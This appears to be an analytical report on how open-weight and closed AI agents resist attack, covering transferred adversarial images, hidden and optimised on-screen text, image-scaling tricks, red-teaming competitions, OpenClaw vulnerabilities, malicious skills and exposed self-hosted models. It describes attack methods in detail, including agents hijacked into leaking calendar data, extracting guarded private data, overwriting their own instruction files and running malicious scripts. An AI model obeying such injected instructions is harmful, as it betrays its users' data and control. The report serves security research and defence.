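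A looser target is of limited use to an attacker who wants to run a program on the victim's computer. A jailbreak succeeds with any wording of a harmful answer, but the software around an agent accepts only commands in the right format. An attack can therefore transfer well for each token and still rarely produce a working command. If a transferred image makes each token 90% likely, the Oxford team's 33-token instruction will appear in full in about 3% of attempts, and their 52-token instruction in about 0.4%.

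### Making one picture pass for another

An attacker can avoid this difficulty by changing what the model perceives and leaving the words to the model. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, start with an ordinary picture *x* and a target picture *t* of something else. They look for a small change δ that makes the first picture resemble the second in several public vision encoders:

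*minimise over δ: D₁( f₁(x + δ), f₁(t) ) + … + D₅( f₅(x + δ), f₅(t) )*

Here *f₁* to *f₅* are the features, or lists of numbers, that five surrogates compute from an image, and each *D* measures the distance between two sets of features. The formula does not include any output text. Each colour value changes by at most 16/255, twice the limit Seip and Hein used for their product photos.

The distance between the two images has two parts. The first measures the angle between the vectors that an encoder produces to summarise each whole image. The second compares the vectors that the encoder produces for small patches of each image. The software sorts each image's patch vectors into ten groups and matches them with the other image's groups, giving less weight to groups that have no good match.

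At each of 300 steps, the software repeats the calculation on five copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance, so that the result depends less on how one encoder processes images. It also gives more weight to surrogates on which the two pictures are becoming more alike. In a test on six commercial models, removing the brightness and colour changes cut average success from 85.5% to 67.5%, while removing the group matching cut it to 69.2%.

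Three of the surrogates were versions of CLIP, a type of encoder trained to match pictures with captions. The others were the encoder DINOv2 and a small open VLM, InternVL3-1B. The researchers tried 1,000 pairs of pictures on each target model and tested the newest group in August 2026.

| Target models | Average success | Lowest and highest | Average for the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
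| Six open-weight models | 86.3% | 82.1–91.0% | 78.5% |
| Six commercial models | 75.0% | 67.2–82.2% | 58.9% |
| Five newer commercial models | 66.7% | 55.7–81.2% | 45.2% |

Success here means only that a model misdescribed a picture. The researchers asked each model to describe the altered picture and the target picture in no more than 25 words each. GPT-4o rated how similar the two captions were, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The test involved no agents and did not require any model to write a command. The altered picture was the whole input, whereas an agent's screenshot would show it among text, buttons and other pictures.

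Jia and colleagues attacked the open models through the same five surrogates as the closed ones and never used the targets' own weights, so the gap between 86.3% and 75.0% does not measure the effect of open weights. Part of the gap may come from the open targets' similarity to the surrogates, since two are larger versions of InternVL3 and a third, LLaVA, has a CLIP encoder.

Newer closed models were not always harder to fool. The attack success rate fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but it rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

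The choice of method mattered far more than the choice of target. With the same surrogates and the same limit on changes, the weakest earlier method succeeded on 0.1% of pairs across the six commercial models, while the new one succeeded on 75.0%. A failed transfer attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, and so are the low rates in *MIRAGE*. The judge also seems to have seldom mistaken chance resemblance for success, since it passed only 0.1% of the weakest method's attempts.

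Filtering the images weakened the attack somewhat. Jia and colleagues tested six filters, including JPEG compression and software that tries to remove adversarial changes, on a subset of 100 pairs. The average success rate against the six commercial models fell from 85.5% without a filter to 68.8% with one. The most effective filter lowered it to 58.7%, while JPEG compression lowered it only to 80.3%. The subset was evidently easier to attack than the full set, where the unfiltered rate was 75.0%, so the size of the drop is more informative than the rates themselves. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the filter, might be weakened less.

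It is unclear what the encoders share that lets one picture mislead so many models. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) identified the fifth of image patches that mattered most to each model and measured the overlap between models. Two random selections of that size would share 20% of their patches. They reported an overlap of about 27% between CLIP and SigLIP, another public encoder, and about 20% between CLIP and LLaVA, no more than chance.

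The overlap with LLaVA rose to about 36% when the researchers used a caption to find the relevant patches. They therefore concentrated their attack on the parts of an image that its caption describes, and report better transfer than earlier encoder-based attacks. This suggests that models are more alike in what they recognise than in which pixels they use to recognise it. That would help explain why attacks that imitate a real picture transfer better than attacks that exploit one model's quirks, although this evidence doesn't prove it.

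### Hidden text that a model can read

An attacker who can make a model misperceive an image comes closer to controlling the model when it perceives an instruction. In May 2026, Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* described an attack that uses a target sentence instead of a target picture. The researchers started with pictures of text that was too small, blurred or rotated for the attack to work. They then altered the pixels so that four public embedding models, which place images and text in a common space, put each picture closer to the sentence it contained. The calculation took 100 steps, changed no pixel value by more than 12.5% and required no access to the target models.

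The researchers tested 50 harmful requests under five kinds of degradation. On heavily blurred text, the success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0% to 28% (14 of 50 requests). On text rotated by 90 degrees, the success rate for GPT-4o rose from 0% to 16% (eight of 50).

The zeros arise because Cisco chose requests that worked on both models as plain text but failed on both as a degraded picture. An attacker would have done better by typing them. The advantage of the altered pictures is that a person, or a filter that extracts text from images, would struggle to read them.

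Making text readable to a model did not always make the model follow it. With very small text, GPT-4o initially failed to read 35 of the 50 pictures and refused ten. After the alteration, it failed to read only ten but refused 28, and the attack succeeded just one more time. Claude was more compliant with the blurred text once it could read it. For text turned on its side, both models also refused less often after the alteration, so the changes seem to have affected refusals as well as legibility.

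Refusals may protect an agent less than they protect a chatbot, because an instruction to open a web page or forward a file can look ordinary, whereas the requests in Cisco's experiment were harmful in themselves. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* gives the example of a web page banner with hidden instructions for an agent to send out the user's data. Cisco's experiment didn't include an agent, so this example is only a plausible extension of its results.

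### What secret weights protect

Keeping weights secret protects a model much better against being made to take a specific action than against being made to misread an image. Transferred patches made closed models choose an exact action in 8% to 13% of tasks, while transferred pictures made them describe the wrong thing in 56% to 82% of cases. This comparison is only rough, because the studies also used different numbers of surrogates and different picture sizes. But the two transfer results in the previous section are consistent with it, since changes computed on image encoders affected closed models more than changes aimed at a VLM's attention did.

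How much this protects a user depends on the agent's job. An attacker who wants the agent to copy a private key needs it to write a precise command, and computed images are a poor way to get one without the weights. A dishonest seller may only need the agent to mistake a cheap bag for an expensive one. The agent will then write a valid command by itself to buy the wrong product, so the seller doesn't need to know the command's format.

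As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of transferred images on a complete closed agent, such as OpenAI's computer-use system. Dai and colleagues came closest, but they ran closed models inside open-source software. Han and colleagues report that their images transferred to VLMs that weren't used to compute them, but they attacked web agents whose code they could study.

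A complete product might be harder to attack, because its software can resize the screenshot in an unknown way, filter the input or ask the user before acting. Even with the right weights, Liu and colleagues usually failed to change the victim's machine. But an agent takes many screenshots during a task, and each one that includes the attacker's picture may give the attack another chance.

Developers can't remove this exposure by keeping the weights of their closed models secret, because it depends on models that they and others have already published. OpenAI released CLIP, and Cisco and Jia et al. both used versions of it to attack GPT models. Withdrawing such encoders now would achieve little, since anyone can already get a copy.

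Another open encoder probably adds little danger unless it resembles a closed product more closely than existing ones do. Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks transferred best from near-copies of the target. A company that publishes a small version of its closed model, with the same vision encoder or much of the same training, could therefore give attackers a better surrogate than any they have now. The danger would be greatest if the two versions shared most of their weights, because sharing an encoder was not enough for attacks to transfer in the 2024 experiments.

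## Attacks that need no weights, and how open and closed agents compare under them

An attacker can hijack an agent without computing an adversarial image. On-screen text, trial and error, and image-resizing tricks can work on any model that accepts images from untrusted sources. Because these attacks don't use weights, researchers can test open and closed models with the same access to both, which makes for a fairer comparison than with computed images.

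### Text on the screen

The simplest attack is plain prompt injection, where the attacker writes an instruction in an advert, a sidebar or a scanned document. But the user has asked for something else, and the model may treat the instruction as part of the page rather than as a command. A fake pop-up window requires even less of the agent, which only has to click a button.

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested plain instructions on three open-weight and three closed models. They paired 100 document images with ordinary user questions and wrote on each image an instruction to make an unrelated tool call, which is a request for the agent code to run a function, such as one that pays a bill. An attack counted as a success only if the model named the right function with exactly the right details. Attacks succeeded in 8% of cases on average on the open models and 9% on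 the closed ones, so neither group was noticeably safer from this crude attack.

### Learning from the model's replies

An attacker can do better by sending many images and building on whatever works. In principle, the attacker can even work out the gradient this way, by testing one colour value at a time, as in the toy model. But a real model's gradient changes with the image, so for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels the attacker has to send about 150,000 queries at every step. The Oxford team's quickest patches took 600 steps, which would mean about 90 million queries at that size. A closed product also tends to return only text, without the probabilities that the attacker needs to measure.

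Practical attacks therefore search a much smaller space than the set of all possible pixel changes. Chen and colleagues searched for the wording of a single line of text at the top of the image. The line gave the model the opening words of its reply instead of describing a task. The model could then also answer the user's question, so the attacker's request competed less with the user's.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposed 32 versions of the line in each round. The researchers sent each version to the target model, and Claude scored the replies from 1 to 10. The best version became the starting point for the next round. The search stopped when an attack succeeded or after 50 rounds (1,600 queries). It used no weights, probabilities or system prompts.

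The researchers also tried to extract private data, such as a health condition, from a system prompt that told the model not to reveal it. The table compares both goals.

| Model | Weights | Tool call, plain instruction | Tool call, reply's opening words supplied | Tool call, full search | Private data, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 0% | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 9% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
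| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 18% | 32% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 24% | 78% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Open | 0% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Open | 1% | 29% | 85% | 82% |

The study's abstract gives success rates above 82% for open-weight models and above 47% for commercial ones, but these are the lowest results in each group. With the full search, the open models made the attacker's tool call in 94% of cases on average, compared with 60% for the closed ones. When the same method was used on the same models to obtain private data, the averages were nearly equal, at 94% for the open models and 96% for the closed ones.

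Successful searches were short, with a median of 12 rounds (384 queries) for GPT-5.5 and 17 rounds (544 queries) for Claude Opus 4.7. Searches against Gemini 3.1 Pro usually succeeded in the first round. Computed images did much worse in the same tests. Two of the three methods that prepared them on open models never worked on any target, and the third produced the tool call in at most 10% of cases. This fits earlier evidence that transferred images are a poor way to obtain an exact command.

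A person might notice the text. When the researchers reduced its contrast until it almost blended into the page, success on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fell from 47% to zero. Very small text also worked poorly on both. Gemini 3.1 Pro still made the tool call in 77% of cases at the lowest contrast, so an attacker could use text that Gemini's users would probably overlook.

These rates apply when the attacker knows the user's question and the document. When Chen and colleagues moved the optimised text to another document with a different question, success fell to 30% on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. They also placed the image in the user's own message. An agent may instead receive screenshots from a tool, and the researchers expect models to give less weight to instructions in tool output.

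### An open agent running a closed model

Chen and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can connect to their chat accounts. In their test, the attacker was an ordinary member of a channel on the chat service Discord where someone else's agent answered messages. OpenClaw's prompts include a warning to the model not to follow instructions in outside messages, and the software adds further warnings around each message.

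The researchers ran most of the test in a simulation. They chose 100 tool calls that would overwrite files the agent loads into its system prompt every time it starts. An attack counted as successful only if it produced the exact call and no visible reply that might alert someone. Text messages alone succeeded in 32% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and never with GPT-5.5. Adding an optimised image raised the rates to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% for GPT-5.5.

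They then sent one of the images, a picture with a sentence on it, along with a text message to a real OpenClaw agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model. The agent overwrote one of its own instruction files, and a follow-up message made it download and run a malicious script.

### Working out hidden preprocessing from outside

Secret preprocessing may also hinder attackers, since they can't easily predict what the model will see if they don't know how a product resizes images. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the firm got around this.

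Suppose software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can use them to spell out an instruction that appears only in the small version, while the other fifteen sixteenths can look like an ordinary photograph. More common methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others. For one such method, the researchers adjusted the most heavily weighted pixels in dark parts of a photograph, so that shrinking it turned the background red and revealed black letters.

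The calculation depends on the resizing method and the software library that carries it out. To identify them, the researchers sent each product test pictures with checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges. Each method distorts these patterns differently, and the differences were usually enough to choose a suitable attack.

In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Hidden text in the picture made the agent send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The agent didn't ask the user first because the default settings for its connection to Zapier, a service that links apps, approved every action automatically. The attack also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an agent from another company. Trail of Bits reported no success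 rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

With an open-weight model, an attacker could have read the resizing method in the published files. Keeping the method secret made the attack more laborious, but test pictures were enough to reveal it. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the picture that the model receives. In the main demonstration, the user uploaded the picture. Hiding text in a picture on a web page is probably harder, because the browser may resize the picture before the agent takes a screenshot.

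### The same attacks on open and closed models

Three other tests compare several models under attacks that need no weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the earliest, which NIST reports in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, a public competition. The newest is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the American developer Reflection AI compares its first open-weight model with ten others.

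| Test | Attack | Number of attempts | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, September 2025 | Malicious instructions meant to divert the agent | Not stated in the announcement | The agent followed the instructions |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Text written by 464 participants, who saw the agent's responses and could try again | 271,588 on 13 models | The agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user |
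| Reflection AI | One fixed message, posing as the user, in an email or other material the agent read | 949 per model in one environment, 560 in another | The agent completed the attacker's goal |
| Chen and colleagues | A line of text in an image, improved by automated search | 100 images per model and goal, up to 1,600 queries each | The exact tool call, or the private data |

CAISI found that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model, the open-weight R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than those running US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The ratio doesn't show how often either group failed. The evaluation compared models by country rather than by whether their weights were public, and one of the four US models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has public weights. The US Commerce Department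 presented the results as proof of American dominance over "adversary AI", which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, was potentially more robust against hijacking than the others it had evaluated. This suggests that robustness varies a good deal among open models.

The competition is stronger evidence because the attackers were people who could adapt. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with government institutes and several AI developers. The participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and the organisers asked the providers to switch off any separate filters. The attackers could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be outside the competition.

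Participants found successful attacks against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, had a rate of 4.8%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about eight tries for an even chance of success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly 140 against Claude Opus 4.5. But the difficulty depended on the task, since no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of its 37 scenarios.

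Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Of these, 53% succeeded against the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B, 51% against Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Open models were generally among the more vulnerable in the competition, but some closed models were no better. Anthropic's models did best. Anthropic had also proposed the competition and advised on its design, but the models had anonymous names, which makes it less likely that its involvement affected the ranking.

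Scenarios in which the agent worked from screenshots are the most relevant to computer-use agents. Attacks in these scenarios succeeded 16.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, in both cases more often than in the other scenarios. Three of the four open models were left out because they couldn't process images, so the competition provides little evidence about how open and closed computer-use agents compare.

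Reflection AI tested only open-weight models, but it ran them all in the same agent code with the same attack. Its main environment is based on AgentDojo, an open-source test of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks that CAISI had earlier used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack's success rate was 0% for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 3.1% for Reflection AI's own model, Beam, 32.5% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 43.4% for Inkling 1T. Knowing only that a model had public weights would therefore have been almost no help in predicting its performance in this test.

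The developer made these measurements itself, though it would have had little reason to invent a ranking that put its own model eighth. The 0% rates are a bigger concern, because the attack never changed. Gray Swan also tested Beam, using software that adapts its attacks and makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios the software could eventually succeed. A model that resisted one fixed message every time might do no better against an attacker who keeps trying.

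### Why some models resist better

The attackers in these tests didn't use the weights, so the visibility of the weights can't explain the gaps between open and closed models. If the same sentence works as an attack on an open model but fails on a closed one, the cause must be some other difference between the models or in the software around them.

Training is probably the most important difference. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed Reflection AI's fixed message in 17.9% of cases and its successor, V4.1 Flash, in none, although both have public weights and ran in the same software. A similar drop occurred between two closed models, from 45% of the competition's attacks working on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. These tests don't describe what either developer changed, so improvements other than training may have contributed.

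Training a model specifically against prompt injection does not guarantee resistance to it either. Participants often broke Meta's SecAlign-70B, an open model that had received such training. The set of successful attacks contains 217 that worked on SecAlign-70B, compared with 44 for Claude Opus 4.5, even though the organisers kept at most nine per scenario and SecAlign-70B took part in fewer scenarios.

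Size is a weaker explanation. The open models in *Repeat-After-Me* had 27 to 38 billion parameters and were probably much smaller than the closed ones, which could account for some of the gap in tool calls. But Inkling 1T, whose name suggests a trillion parameters, did worst in Reflection AI's test. In the competition, more capable Claude models resisted attacks better than less capable ones, but across all the models, robustness was only weakly linked to scores on a difficult science exam. With only 13 models, that link could easily be chance.

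Added software can matter as much as the choice of model. Reflection AI used a short policy in its agent's prompt to instruct the model to treat outside content as data and ignore any instructions in it. This cut the attack success rate on Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1%. Chen and colleagues used another model to extract the text from each image and labelled that text as untrusted. This cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's tool-call rate from 85% to 5%, but 21% of the images still worked on GPT-5.5. Neither team let the attacker adapt to the defence, so the real protection is probably smaller.

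A closed provider can run such filters on its own servers for every customer. Someone who downloads a model has to add them, and many won't. This is a disadvantage of some open systems, but it comes from how people run them and would remain even if attackers never looked at the weights.

Money affects all of these factors. A large developer can hire people to attack its models and train on the results, and it may have better access to attacks that others find. After the competition, Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on the open-weight ones. The public received the test software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model, so a small open project would have less to train on.

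### An experiment that could separate the causes

None of these comparisons can measure the effect of openness, because the open and closed models also differ in training, size and surrounding software. To isolate that effect, researchers could give one model's weights to a randomly chosen half of the attackers, while the other half used the same model only through an ordinary interface. Both groups would have the same goals, time and number of queries. Any difference between their success rates would come from access to the weights.

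The researchers could repeat this with a larger and a smaller model from the same family, with and without training against prompt injection, and with and without a filter. Counting access to the weights as a fourth variable, that makes 16 combinations. To reliably distinguish a success rate of 3% from one of 5%, they would need about 1,500 independent attempts for each combination, or 24,000 in total. They would need more in practice, because attempts by the same person are not independent. The competition collected more than 240,000 attempts.

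Such an experiment would show how much of a measured gap disappears when an open model gets the same training and filters as a closed one, which matters to anyone deciding whether to publish weights. It would not show what happens once a model has been public for a year and thousands of people have studied it.

### What a closed provider can do about probing

A closed provider can see the queries an attacker sends while searching for a successful image. It can limit each account's requests, ban accounts that appear to be running attacks, and change the model or its filters without announcing it. Someone attacking an open-weight model can rehearse on their own computer, where nobody can do any of this, so open weights help attackers even if they never compute a gradient. This advantage didn't affect the tests above, in which the attackers had to query open and closed models alike.

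Request limits do little to stop an attack that needs only a few hundred queries. The median search against GPT-5.5 used 384 images, which an agent that captures 30 screenshots per task sends in about 13 tasks, so the volume would not look unusual. A defender might still notice dozens of images showing the same document with a different line at the top. An attacker could respond by changing the document as well or by spreading the queries over several ordinary accounts.

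Banning an account also comes too late if the attacker has already found a working image. The final attack runs in the victim's account, where the provider sees a regular customer whose agent has come across one unusual picture. Attackers can also reuse what they learn. Chen and colleagues collected wordings that had worked and tried them without further search, which raised the success rate for tool calls on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32% to 75%.

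An attacker can avoid the target's provider during preparation by developing the attack on another company's model. Text that Chen and colleagues optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 worked on GPT-5.5 in 20% of cases and on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39%, about half as often as text optimised directly on those models. OpenAI and Google would not have seen the preparation, though Anthropic could have.

Open models seem to be less useful for this kind of rehearsal. In the competition, no attack that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same pattern, in which attacks transfer well from robust models to weaker ones but not the other way round. A robust open-weight model could change this, because attackers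 could then practise on a demanding target in private.

Unannounced updates to a closed model can break an attack between rehearsal and use, but an attacker can test the image again shortly before releasing it. The updates can also leave a company that tested its agent in August unable to tell whether the results still hold in October, whereas a company running downloaded weights knows that its model is the one it tested.

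## Published agent code and self-hosted installations

An attacker who can't mislead the model may still get in through the agent code, which controls which commands can run and often stores the user's passwords. When the code is public, attackers and people who want to fix mistakes can both look for them without accessing a user's computer.

The best-documented case is OpenClaw, the open-source assistant from the Discord experiment in the previous section. It came out in November 2025 under another name and became very popular in January 2026. It usually runs on the user's own machine and can execute commands, read files and control a browser.

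### What attackers and reviewers can learn from the code

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 according to which part of the program was at fault.

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks logins | 121 |
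| Chat adapters | Receive messages and check who may give orders | 119 |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's tool calls | 69 |
| Container boundary | Confines the agent's commands | 39 |
| Plug-ins and skills | Add abilities written by other people | 28 |
| Model's context | Holds everything the model reads | 11 |
| Three other parts | Connect to the operating system, the model provider and other agents | 6 |

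Most of these are ordinary software faults. Only 11 concern what the model reads, the category that includes prompt injection and adversarial images. That count probably understates the danger from such attacks, because advisories usually describe faults that developers can fix in the code. The image described in the previous section hijacked an OpenClaw agent without relying on a coding error.

The command policy shows how public code can help an attacker. It compares the text of each command with a list of permitted ones, on the assumption that the text shows which program will run. Someone who reads the code can see which spellings it recognises and look for another way to write a forbidden command. Researchers found several unrelated ways to do this. On 11 June, GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, listed another flaw in how OpenClaw checks commands. With a closed agent on a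 provider's servers, an outsider would have to find alternative spellings by trial and error.

A reviewer who reads the same code can also see why mistakes recur. OpenClaw had adapters for 15 chat services, and each one separately checked who was allowed to give orders. The recurring mistake was to rely on details that senders could change, such as a display name. A tester without the code might find this mistake in one adapter and have no reason to suspect the other 14. Suwansathit and colleagues concluded that scattered checks were OpenClaw's main structural weakness, because attackers can combine flaws in several parts even after developers fix one of them.

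Published code also shows an agent's default settings, including where it keeps its secrets. According to the security company Tenable, OpenClaw stored access keys in plain text files. An attacker who knows where those files are can write malware that targets them. But anyone who installs the program can find the files on their own disk, so keeping the code private would have hidden very little.

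### One flaw in an open agent and one in a closed agent

Public code helped researchers find OpenClaw's best-known flaw. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (depthfirst, 2026) describes how the company's automated auditing software traced data through several files. OpenClaw's control page would accept a new server address from a link, connect to it at once and send it the user's login token, though none of these steps was dangerous by itself.

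A researcher at the company combined this with a second flaw, a missing check on which websites could connect to the agent. Once a user visited a malicious page, an attacker could take over the agent, turn off its confirmation requests and run commands on the computer. GitLab notes in its vulnerability database that the flaw affected even installations that accepted only local connections, because the user's own browser contacted the attacker's server.

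The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers released a fix for the flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, on 30 January 2026. A second person had reported the same bug, so attackers could probably have found it too, but depthfirst mentions no attack that used it. Keeping the code private might not have hidden the first flaw, because the control page runs in the browser, where anyone who installs OpenClaw can inspect it.

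Microsoft 365 Copilot, a closed assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents, had a comparably serious flaw called EchoLeak. Researchers at Aim Security found it from outside. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send internal data to an attacker, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything.

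The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the discovery of the OpenClaw flaw to late January, so its developers fixed it in days, whereas Microsoft took about four months to fix the Copilot flaw. But Microsoft's fix protected every customer at once, while each OpenClaw owner had to install an update. The two flaws are too different to show whether open-source or closed developers usually fix flaws faster.

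### Agents that anyone on the internet can reach

Many owners put their OpenClaw control page on the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 such installations on 31 January 2026, most of which still required an access token. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard, another security company, counted 40,214 and judged that attackers could run their own commands on 12,812 of them. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 installations, over 15,000 of them vulnerable to known attacks of that kind.

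The largest total is 23 times the smallest, probably because the searches differed in method as well as date. The two estimates of how many installations an attacker could take over are much closer to each other and are a better guide to the danger.

It is unclear whether the owners or the developers were responsible for OpenClaw installations accepting connections from any network. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting SecurityScorecard's research, writes that OpenClaw did this by default. Censys writes that it accepted only local connections by default, and depthfirst's account is consistent with this. The default may have depended on the version or the way people installed it. Because the code is public, anyone can check the default for a particular version.

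Public code did not cause this exposure. Censys found the installations by searching for the title of the control page, which an attacker could do without reading any code. The SANS Internet Storm Center used a decoy system to record 52 probes for OpenClaw and other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April 2026.

The harm a stranger can do depends on what the owner lets the agent do. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) uses a standard list of software weaknesses to classify problems reported on Reddit and GitHub. Access problems, such as control pages open to strangers and overly broad permissions, were the largest group, with 184 of the 521 entries.

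### Malicious extensions

OpenClaw users can add "skills", packages of instructions and code that give the agent new abilities, from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones (12%), 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 (8%).

Most of these skills used a fake installation step. A skill advertised as a digital wallet tracker or video summariser came with instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords and files. The attackers didn't need to find a flaw in OpenClaw's code. Unit 42 points out that a skill has the same permissions as the agent, so a malicious skill can use every account and file that the agent can.

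The harm came from a marketplace with few checks and those broad permissions. A closed agent with a similar marketplace would have the same problem, and Koi had already seen similar tactics in marketplaces for browser extensions. Public code helped defenders, because Koi could read what the skills did. But a quick look would not always have been enough, since two of the skills had a back door in the middle of a working search function.

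### Open models on home computers and servers

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes a joint study with Censys of computers running Ollama, an open-source program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Over 293 days of scanning, the researchers found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that strangers could reach. More than a third appeared only once, and about 23,000 persistent ones accounted for most of the observations.

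Ollama accepts only local connections unless the owner changes a setting, so the exposure came from how people hosted the models. Anyone who finds an exposed computer may be able to use its model to write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense, with no provider watching for abuse.

About 48% of the computers had models labeled as able to call tools, though the label doesn't prove that the owner has connected the model to any files or programs. SentinelOne considers the combination of tools, public access and weak login checks the most serious risk. Models on 22% of the computers could process images, so an attacker might also influence them with instructions in a picture.

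According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, the researchers could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models observed, though nobody knows what the hidden prompts contained. Reuters also reported hundreds of cases where someone had explicitly removed the guardrails. SentinelOne itself counted at least 201 computers with a standard "uncensored" prompt. Such a prompt changes only a model's instructions, whereas the "abliterated" models described earlier have altered weights.

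These results show how exposed self-hosted installations are, not how dangerous open weights are. Open weights let people run a model at home, but a company that offers the same model from well-managed servers doesn't expose it in this way. A closed program can be just as exposed if customers install it on their own servers and configure it badly. Open weights do remove a provider's ability to cut off abusive customers, because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded.

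Owners often compress a model so that it fits on ordinary hardware, which changes its weights slightly and might weaken an adversarial image computed on the original. An attacker could avoid this problem by downloading the same compressed version that many victims use and computing the image on that. In the study, 48% of the computers used the same compression format, and the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families dominated.

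### Why fixes reach self-hosted agents slowly

When a provider fixes a hosted agent, every customer gets the fix. Discourse, which makes open-source forum software of the same name, can update all the copies it hosts within hours (Discourse, 2026), but people who run their own copies have to update them individually.

On 9 February 2026, ten days after OpenClaw's developers fixed the control-page flaw, SiliconANGLE reported that only a minority of the exposed installations were running the latest version. Some of the others may have had an earlier version that included the fix. Bitdefender also reported that thousands of installations lacked fixes that were already available.

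A simple calculation shows how long the danger can last. If 5% of the remaining owners update each day, the share who still have the flawed version after *t* days is

*0.95ᵗ*

This leaves 60% exposed after ten days and 21% after 30. In practice, some owners update automatically and others never do, so the decline probably starts fast and then slows.

Owners also have many updates to keep up with. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, collected 602 OpenClaw advisories published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. At that rate, someone who updates once a month will be about 170 fixes behind by the next update.

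A published fix can also help attackers target people who haven't installed it. SonicWall explained the control-page flaw by showing the faulty code and the developers' fix. Zhang and colleagues similarly used OpenClaw's public history to find the version just before each fix, and recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of the 602 advisories.

The researchers used the 229 older flaws to write rules for two standard code-scanning tools, then tested the rules on 217 newer ones. Without the rules, the tools detected 21.7% and 13.8% of the newer flaws. With the rules, they detected 66.8% and 75.1%. These figures are generous because any warning in a file that the developers later changed counted as a detection. When the researchers checked 50 warnings about the current code, 44 were false alarms.

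Attackers and developers can both use these rules, and both have to deal with the false alarms. But an attacker can stop after finding one useful flaw, while the developers need to find and repair as many as possible.

Attackers can also compare two versions of a closed program, which takes more work but can reveal what the developer fixed. They can't do this with an agent that runs only on the provider's servers, because they never get a copy of either version. Keeping the agent on the provider's servers therefore hides fixes from attackers better than a closed licence does.

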